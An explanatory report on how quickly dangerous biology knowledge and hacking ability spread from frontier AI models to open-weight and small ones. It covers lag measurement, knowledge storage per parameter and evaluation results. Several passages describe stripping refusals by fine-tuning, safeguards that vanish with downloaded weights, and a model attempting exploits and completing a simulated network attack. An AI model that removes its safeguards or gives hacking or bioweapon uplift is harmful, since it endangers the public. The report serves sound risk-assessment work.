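# How quickly dangerous biology knowledge and hacking ability reach small and open AI models

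## Small, open and frontier models, and the capabilities that matter for misuse

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or computer code in reply to a request. Its abilities depend on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts to reduce the program's errors. New abilities mostly appear first in the most capable models, which a handful of companies build and run on their own servers. Some months later, other developers publish models with similar test scores that anyone can download. Later still, models small enough to run on a home computer reach similar scores. For most abilities this spread is good, because it makes AI cheaper and lets people keep their data private. Experts in misuse worry most about deep knowledge of biology, which could help someone make a weapon, and the ability to break into computer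 networks with little human help. It is unclear whether these two abilities spread as fast as ordinary help with coding.

### Two ways to count parameters

A model's size is usually measured in parameters, but many recent models have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a given token. The active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, but the total count determines how much memory the model takes up, because any expert may be needed for the next token.

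The models range from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to Kimi K3, the flagship of the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The figures below for gpt-oss-20b come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Moonshot AI describes its model in the *Kimi K3* model card.

| | gpt-oss-20b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights published | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 2.8 trillion |
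| Active parameters per token | 3.6 billion | 104 billion |
| Share active | about 17% | about 4% |
| Experts chosen per token | 4 of 32 | 16 of 896 |

Kimi K3 has about 134 times as many total parameters as gpt-oss-20b, but only about 29 times as many active parameters, the ones used on each token. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of the smaller model's speed and energy use, explains that a model with this design takes less compute to run than a "dense" model of similar total size, which uses all its parameters on every token.

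### Open is not the same as small

Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, whatever its size. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only these weights. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the two terms because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

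Whether a model is open depends on how its developer releases it, and that can change quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, when the model was a week old and still closed. The model's abilities were the same four days later when Moonshot AI put the weights online, which Yicai reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

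A small model is one that runs on a single consumer graphics card, which today means up to roughly 30 to 40 billion parameters. The model gpt-oss-20b is both open and small. OpenAI stored most of its weights at about four bits each, so it runs in 16 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 is also open, but it needs data-centre hardware. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, some are about 400 times larger than others, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) sensibly concludes that nobody should assess their risks as a single category.

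A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for parameters or training effort, and treats its boundary as moving. A very large model can therefore be behind the frontier, and a frontier model will lose that status as more capable models appear.

A capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level on a test and a model of another class reaching the same level. The lag to open weights ends when a downloadable model of any size reaches that level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag at four to seven months for hacking. The lag to small models ends when a model that runs on one consumer graphics card reaches the level. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI,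 estimated this lag at six to twelve months for general tests in August 2025. The two estimates cover different abilities at different dates, so subtracting one from the other would not give a meaningful result.

The difference between the lags matters because it affects who gets the ability. Running Kimi K3 requires expensive equipment, which a person must either own or rent from a company that could notice what they are doing. Someone running a model on a gaming card at home doesn't have to go through any company.

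### How abilities spread, and which protections stay behind

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student needs only the teacher's outputs, so a developer can distil even a closed-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can help developers behind the frontier catch up sooner.

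*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data or tasks. A clinic might use it to get better medical notes, and an attacker might use it to remove a model's trained refusals or add hazardous expertise. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI fine-tuned it both to remove refusals and to add hazardous expertise. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the resulting model still did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either biology or hacking.

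*Frontier-only safeguards* are protections that work only while a developer controls the model, such as misuse filters, account checks and restricted access. In an October 2024 plan published alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic described several layers: vetting users who need looser settings, automatically filtering requests and answers, running slower checks afterwards, and quickly fixing any ways people find around the other layers. These safeguards run on the developer's systems, so they don't come with a downloaded model.

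Open models come with refusal training, but AISI describes it as often easy to reverse for anyone who holds the weights. A sturdier option is *data filtering*, which removes hazardous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. OpenAI did this for the gpt-oss models, chiefly for dangerous biology. Closed models can also have weak safeguards. Kimi K3 was still closed when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, and its protections did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

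### What makes a capability matter for misuse

Most of what a language model can do gives a criminal little that a search engine does not. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its rules on dangerous capabilities set five criteria for deciding which ones to prepare for in advance: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. To study how capabilities spread, it is simpler to ask how much harm a capability could do, how few people have the skill, and whether the model supplies what an attacker lacks.

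The definition of severe risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A single scam email causes far less harm than that, and people who can write a plausible one have always been common.

It is harder to show that a model offers attackers something scarce, because their alternatives keep improving. The term *uplift* means how much better people do at a task with a model's help than with ordinary resources such as web search. Marginal risk is the extra risk from a release beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss-120b, arguing that its release would change little because other open-weight models already scored at or near its level on most biology tests. That argument is fair for one release but weak for a long series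 of them, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, small increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable by itself.

Misuse of biology could cause great harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pandemic-scale threats among the dangers to prevent, and sets a goal of keeping such capabilities out of novices' hands. The skill is also scarce, partly because so much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, such as how to tell why a cell culture died. Models can supply some of this knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. But a novice must still obtain the equipment and regulated materials and do the work by hand, and some experts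 think those barriers remain high. In 2025, several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

A model can carry out a hack as well as advise on one, because the target is software and the model can type commands. AISI uses two kinds of test. A *narrow cyber task* tests a single skill, such as finding the flaw in a web page, while a *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out an attack of many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. The range has no defenders and contains a deliberately planted way in, so the result is evidence about small, badly protected networks, not well-defended ones such as a bank's. Hacking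 also usually causes financial loss and disruption, whereas the worst case in biology is mass death. But a hacker needs no laboratory and can run many copies of a model at once.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Evaluators have paid less attention to chemistry than to biology, so most of the evidence in the first category is about biology.

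### The hypothesis and its three ingredients

The hypothesis is that the ability to help with scripted coding spreads quickly to small and open models, while the abilities needed for knowledge-heavy biology and long hacking operations spread slowly. Scripted coding means short, well-specified jobs, such as writing a function or fixing a bug, where running the code shows at once whether it works.

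We can expect a difference because a capability has several ingredients, which may not all fit equally well into a smaller or cheaper model. Stored facts are what a model can recall without looking them up, like the conditions under which a particular virus grows. Learned procedures are methods that carry over from one problem to the next, like tracing an error back through a program. Reliability over many steps is the ability to avoid mistakes that would ruin the whole attempt. Scripted coding relies on procedures. Biology relies heavily on facts, many of them obscure, and a long attack needs procedures and a great deal of reliability.

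OpenAI's two open models suggest that smaller models fall further behind on factual recall than on procedural skill. The company built them in much the same way, but gpt-oss-120b has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b. At the highest reasoning setting and with tools, the small model scored 98.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition and the large one 97.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, they scored 60.7% and 62.4%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without the internet, the small model got 6.7% right and the large one 16.8%. OpenAI says the weak factual scores are expected because smaller models hold less knowledge of the world.

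A small difference in two models' reliability on single steps can become a large difference on a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the attack about 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power), while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it about 72% of the time. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, which reduces this effect, but only within their *token budget*, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt.

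Kimi K3's results also fit the hypothesis, which predicts near-parity on shorter technical work and a wide gap on long attacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Moonshot AI reports 88.3 for K3 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed-weight OpenAI model. On the long attack, "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so size alone probably does not explain the gap, and training may matter more. If biology is difficult because models must store so much knowledge, that limit should hold back small models much more than large open ones, and the two lags could diverge.

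One weakness of this breakdown is that its ingredients are hard to separate in practice. When a model stalls halfway through a range, AISI cannot tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A second weakness is that models may be able to look facts up instead of remembering them. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) covers a defensive security exercise in which models search a library of reports on known threats. On the research step, the small model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93 and Kimi K3 scored 0.86. This is only one step of one benchmark, graded by other AI models, but if the same pattern held for virology, the biology half of the hypothesis would be wrong. Later sections explain how to measure a lag and then test each ingredient in turn.

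## How a lag between models is measured in months

The simplest way to measure a capability lag is to take a later model's score, find the earliest frontier model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same tests. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index, on November 4, 2026. The earliest frontier model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had been released 64 days before.

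By December 3, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model coming out. The lag at a model's release is fixed, while the lag on a given date grows by a day every day until a stronger open model comes out, and then drops. Published estimates use both measures, which is one reason they differ.

Release dates are also a compromise, because developers have their models before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch in April 2026, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Counting from the day a developer first had an ability would make most lags longer.

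All of these figures measure past lags. Anyone relying on frontier-only safeguards also wants to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one, which requires a forecast. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that the best Chinese model was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would need 11 months to match Mythos Preview. That forecast now looks too slow. Roughly seven months after Mythos Preview's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated about level with Mythos Preview. The two comparisons use different indexes, though, so this is only a rough check.

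### Why points and months can disagree

A gap can also be expressed in points. If the frontier improves at a steady rate, then:

lag in months ≈ points behind ÷ points the frontier gains per month

The lag in months therefore changes when the frontier speeds up or slows down, even if the gap in points stays the same. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150 and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, a score of 158. That eight-point gain took about eight and a half months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, scored 166. The second eight-point gain took a little over four months.

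If a follower had stayed exactly eight points behind throughout, its lag would have halved, from about eight and a half months to about four, because the frontier sped up. If it had slipped to ten points behind, its lag would still have fallen, to a little over five months. When the frontier slows down, a follower's lag in months can grow even while it closes part of the gap in points.

The gap between a frontier model and an open one is better measured in months when estimating how long defenders have to prepare, and in points when estimating how much more the frontier model can do on the same day.

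### Models that fit on one graphics card

The main estimate for small models comes from an August 2025 study by Epoch AI. Epoch first calculated the largest model that fits on a gaming card. The card's memory has to hold the model's weights, a cache that grows with the length of the text, and some overhead. With the weights compressed to about four bits each, the limit was about 28 billion parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090.

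For each of four measures, Epoch AI then picked out the best models under those limits over time, fitted one straight line to their scores and another to the frontier's scores, and measured the average distance between the lines. The last column below is for gpt-oss-20b alone, and comes from applying the simple subtraction of dates to Epoch AI's data.

| Measure | What it is based on | Average lag of the best small models | Lag of gpt-oss-20b |
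|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests | 6.3 months | 8 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months | 15 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months | 11 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months | 15 months |

The three shorter average lags, from MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and the Artificial Analysis index, are not fully independent, because the index includes the other two benchmarks. LM Arena, the only one of the four based on user preferences, gives a much longer lag. Small models were catching up on LM Arena, however, gaining about 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

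The gpt-oss-20b column shows that a single small model can be much further behind than small models as a group. Different small models lead on different tests, so the average lag applies to someone who picks the best small model for each task.

Epoch AI warned that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The memory calculation also overstates the model size that fits for long tasks, because it is based on about 8,000 tokens of text, while reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens in their answers alone. At that length the cache takes about 15 gigabytes, which by the same arithmetic would cut the RTX 5090's limit to roughly 25 billion parameters. People can fit larger models by compressing them harder or moving part of them to the computer's main memory, with some loss of quality or speed.

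These figures are now more than a year old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research that runs to late October 2026, includes no repeat of the study. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports newer data on home hardware. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score of the best open model that fits on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. But the article measures growth in scores, not a lag, and the laptop has four times as much memory as an RTX 5090. It is unclear whether small models are still six to twelve months behind.

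### Open-weight models of any size

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size lagged behind the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap sometimes closed completely during the period this average covers. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

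In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months. This time, for each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better.

The measured lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Because scores on the index are uncertain, Epoch AI used a lenient rule that treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. That difference is twice the increase from three months to four between the two studies, and the calculation had also changed between them. The two studies are therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

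Epoch AI said four months may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

### How CAISI compares models

In an evaluation published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) used similar statistics and concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a longer lag of about eight months behind the frontier.

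CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who may have sat different exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability *p* that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model solves the task, which is 50% when they are equal. CAISI collected results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then found the values of θ and δ that best fitted the successes and failures. It gave equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

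The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty δ and leaves a ratio that depends only on the two models' capabilities. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds are higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task.

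CAISI reports capability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds, as UK AISI and CAISI explain. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high.

If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 20% of the time, its odds of success are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times that, or 3.5, which is a success rate of 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%. On a harder task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves only 2% of the time, the same calculation gives GPT-5.5 about 22%. The gap in points between the models is the same on both tasks, but their success rates differ by 58 percentage points on the first and 20 on the second.

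CAISI converted the score into a lag in months by comparing it with the scores of earlier US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its results varied a lot from test to test:

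| Test | What it tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 74% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 74% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
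| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on science and mathematics but far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the 285 challenges, so that score is less certain. Some of the gaps in science and mathematics may be small because scores are already near the maximum. If one model scores 97%, another can be at most three points ahead.

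A single capability score fits such an uneven model poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human exam data that the standard methods suit. CAISI had 35 models, while exam boards can draw on thousands of students. Still, CAISI's estimate is in line with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have been seven months behind US ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Both estimates compare countries, which is not quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones.

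### Public tests, private tests and the choice of index

*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the independent Artificial Analysis index and also puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, so DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks is probably not the main reason for the difference between two months and eight. A bigger reason may be that some of CAISI's tests were not public.

One analysis of 17 benchmarks set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. It found that open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

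The most likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers keep adjusting a model until it does well on a known test. Either would raise the score more than the underlying ability. Closed models can also benefit, so the longer lag on private tests implies that open models benefit more.

The lag on private tests may also look longer for other reasons. People who run private tests often send the questions to outside hosting companies so that the model's developer doesn't see them. Some of those companies run open models badly, which would make the lag look too long. Private tests may also measure different things. All three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private, so it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject.

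Even for one model, the choice of index and method can change the answer several times over. These are estimates for Kimi K3:

| Index | How the lag was calculated | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nearest US models above and below (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Distance between trend lines (scaling01) | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to match it (Raschka) | 3.1 months |
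| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | Nearest US models above and below (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | Distance between trend lines (scaling01) | 6.1 months |

scaling01 prefers the Epoch index, partly because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis one. Trend lines have the advantage of smoothing out the luck of release dates, but they react slowly if a model really does break the trend. With so many defensible numbers available, it is not surprising that the headline of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in the same month that the newsletter Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months.

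It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking or growing. On the Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. But the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not take this seriously, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

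### What a general lag cannot say about one skill

A general lag is an average over the skills the tests cover, and the lag for a single skill can be quite different. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months for reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag for hacking. Hacking counted for only a fifth of the total in CAISI's evaluation, so a model could shorten its overall lag by getting much better at mathematics without getting any better at hacking.

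The evidence is even thinner for small models. None of the four measures in Epoch AI's graphics-card study tests hacking or laboratory work. GPQA-Diamond includes biology, but its written questions are a poor test of tacit knowledge. The estimate of six to twelve months is a reasonable starting guess for both biology and hacking, but only tests of those abilities can show whether it is right.

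## Why factual knowledge depends on model size

Small models have trailed frontier models by six to twelve months on general tests, but they may not catch up on obscure facts without bigger hardware. The number of facts a model can store depends on how many parameters it has, and newer training methods have hardly changed that.

A language model stores facts in its parameters rather than in a separate database. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and each error leads to small adjustments in the parameters. If the fact that Adolphe Adam composed the ballet *Giselle* appears often enough, in different wordings, these adjustments add up until the model answers "Adam" when asked who composed it. The model stores this fact as a pattern across many parameters, which also help to store other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, reported that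 removing the last layer of a model near its storage capacity can destroy much more than that layer's proportional share of the model's knowledge.

This sharing limits how much fits. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, treat recall as a matter of picking out a signal from noise. Each fact corresponds to a direction in a space with *N* dimensions, and once there are more facts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so retrieving one fact also picks up traces of others. The model recalls a fact when:

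signal strength > 1/√N (approximately)

Smith and colleagues suggest that repeating a fact in training strengthens its signal, and that making the model larger lowers the noise by adding dimensions. This explanation fits their data, but they acknowledge that others might fit too.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li measured the limit by training models on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because these details were random, a model could only get them right by storing them, and the researchers could calculate how much information there was to store. Picking one of 200 birth cities, for instance, takes about 7.6 bits, because 2 to the power of 7.6 is about 200. A whole biography comes to 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

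They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, the models could store about two bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits, including the names, so storing them at that rate takes a model of roughly 260 million parameters. The models could also use the facts they had stored, since after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

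Changing the set-up changed the capacity:

| Set-up | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 1,000 times | 2 |
| Each fact appears 100 times | 1 |
| 1,000 times, then weights compressed to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 times, then weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 1,000 times, mixture of 32 experts | about 1.5 |
| 100 times, with seven-eighths of the training text being junk | about 0.05 |

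The mixture-of-experts model used only 8.8% of its parameters on each word but kept most of its storage capacity, so capacity depends mainly on the total parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found the same pattern in 41 real mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in their scores on a test of factual recall, while active parameters (those used on each word) explained 41%. A mixture-of-experts design therefore doesn't greatly reduce the memory needed to store the same facts.

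The result for 4-bit weights matters for home users, who usually compress models that far. Epoch AI's limit of about 40 billion parameters for an RTX 5090 assumed 4-bit weights. At 0.7 bits per parameter, a model of that size would hold 28 billion bits of knowledge. A model half the size with 8-bit weights would use about the same memory and hold 40 billion bits. Compressing the larger model to fit the card could therefore leave the user with fewer facts. The loss is probably smaller today, because Allen-Zhu and Li compressed their models after training. DeepSeek's report on its latest models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes simulating 4-bit weights late in training so that the model adapts to them.

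The junk text was made up of biographies of other invented people, so many that each person rarely appeared. It cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a marker in front of every useful biography, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, the loss shrank to a factor of two. A developer's choice of training text can therefore matter as much as a large difference in model size.

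Capacity per parameter varies between experiments and is not always two bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives about 0.8 bits for a different set-up with random labels. These figures differ by a factor of more than four, partly because the experiments used different data and training. But in each of these set-ups, doubling the parameters roughly doubled the capacity.

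### Room for a specialist field

At two bits per parameter, capacities work out as follows:

| Parameters | Example | Maximum knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | A model for an ordinary gaming computer | 1.75 gigabytes |
| 40 billion | About the most that fits on an RTX 5090 | 10 gigabytes |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 700 gigabytes |

A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimated that English Wikipedia and all English-language textbooks together contain less than that. But the 14-billion-bit capacity assumes that each fact appears 1,000 times in the training text. Few facts appear that often in practice, so real models of that size know much less.

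A single specialist field needs far less room. A field of a million facts, at 50 bits each, would take up about 6 megabytes, or 25 million parameters at full capacity, which is less than 0.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model. A small model therefore has room for the core of virology, but not for virology in depth along with every other subject in equal depth.

Training determines which facts a small model stores within that limit. Most developers want a general assistant, so virology shares that space with song lyrics and football results. Someone who cared about only one field could give it a much larger share, and a developer can keep hazardous facts out by filtering them from the training data. Fine-tuning can also add facts later, often by training a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, and leaving the rest unchanged. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), an adapter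 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least two bits per added parameter. The test used random sequences, so it shows that an adapter has room for specialist facts, but not that the model could reason well with them.

### Rare facts go first

Every textbook covers the core of a field, but many of the details that practitioners need appear in only a few papers, and models tend to miss them. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how many documents in a small model's training data contained the answer to each test question. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 documents as when it appeared in one to five. Very small models do even worse. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) added synthetic text to the training data because models with 163 million parameters could not reliably learn rare facts from natural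 text.

Smith and colleagues measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from fields with millions of publications to ones with fewer than 50, and checked whether the references were real. For 16 of the models, which all use every parameter on every word, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

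Here *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that CAISI uses. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality across those 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single developer's family of models.

In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 22 points out of 100 in Meta's Llama family, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 8 points across all the families. At those rates, a model ten times larger could match a smaller one on a topic with several hundred times fewer publications. This is why a large model's advantage is greatest on obscure subjects and nearly disappears on famous ones, where both models are close to the top of the curve.

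A famous subject can still have obscure details. On Li's questions about universities, museums, bridges and similar places, models got the names of the best-known ones right 73% of the time but their founding years only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a bridge without giving the year it opened. The same is probably true of a well-studied virus. Its name and symptoms are widely published, but the conditions that make a particular laboratory procedure succeed may appear in only a handful of papers.

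Extended reasoning helps only a little. Across 30 models that Li tested with and without it, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, and it did not help on the most obscure questions.

### What small and large models score

The wide gap between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, is typical of other model families. Google later made SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the test cut to 1,000 questions. The GPT-5 scores below come from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark results.

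| Models | Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5, both with reasoning | SimpleQA | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 34.1% | 57.9% |

The two tests are different, so only comparisons within a row are fair. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of the GPT-5 models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash is smaller but still much too large for a gaming graphics card.

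A model can also score low because it declines to guess. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when asked without further instructions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess, which cut the average refusal rate from 15% to under 1%. Scores from before that change, or from other testers who don't give this instruction, can understate a cautious model's knowledge.

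Frontier models also have gaps in their factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The most accurate model in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of them correctly.

### Facts per parameter have barely improved

Li tested whether developers were learning to pack more facts into each parameter, which would let small models catch up in time. The test used 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, from capital cities to the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points to the score. A model with 40 billion parameters should therefore score about 29 points below one the size of Kimi K3.

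Li then compared models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. At that rate, a 40-billion-parameter model would take about 19 years to make up the 29 points, or more than seven years at the fastest rate within Li's margin of error. These projections extend too far to be taken literally, but both are much longer than a lag of six to twelve months. By contrast, models of a fixed size gained about two points a month on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

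Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found serious problems. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code did not score models the way Li's paper described. Li had also used the test to estimate the sizes of closed models, but those estimates are unreliable. The original estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, the rerun gave about 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion. The finding about time held up much better. Benjamin and Lawrence tried several other ways of analysing the data, and recall at a fixed size stayed roughly flat over time in all of them.

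The questions are about places, institutions and researchers, and none tests laboratory biology. But the reason for the result should apply to biology too. Like the year a museum opened, many experimental details can't be worked out from general principles.

### Why procedures spread more easily

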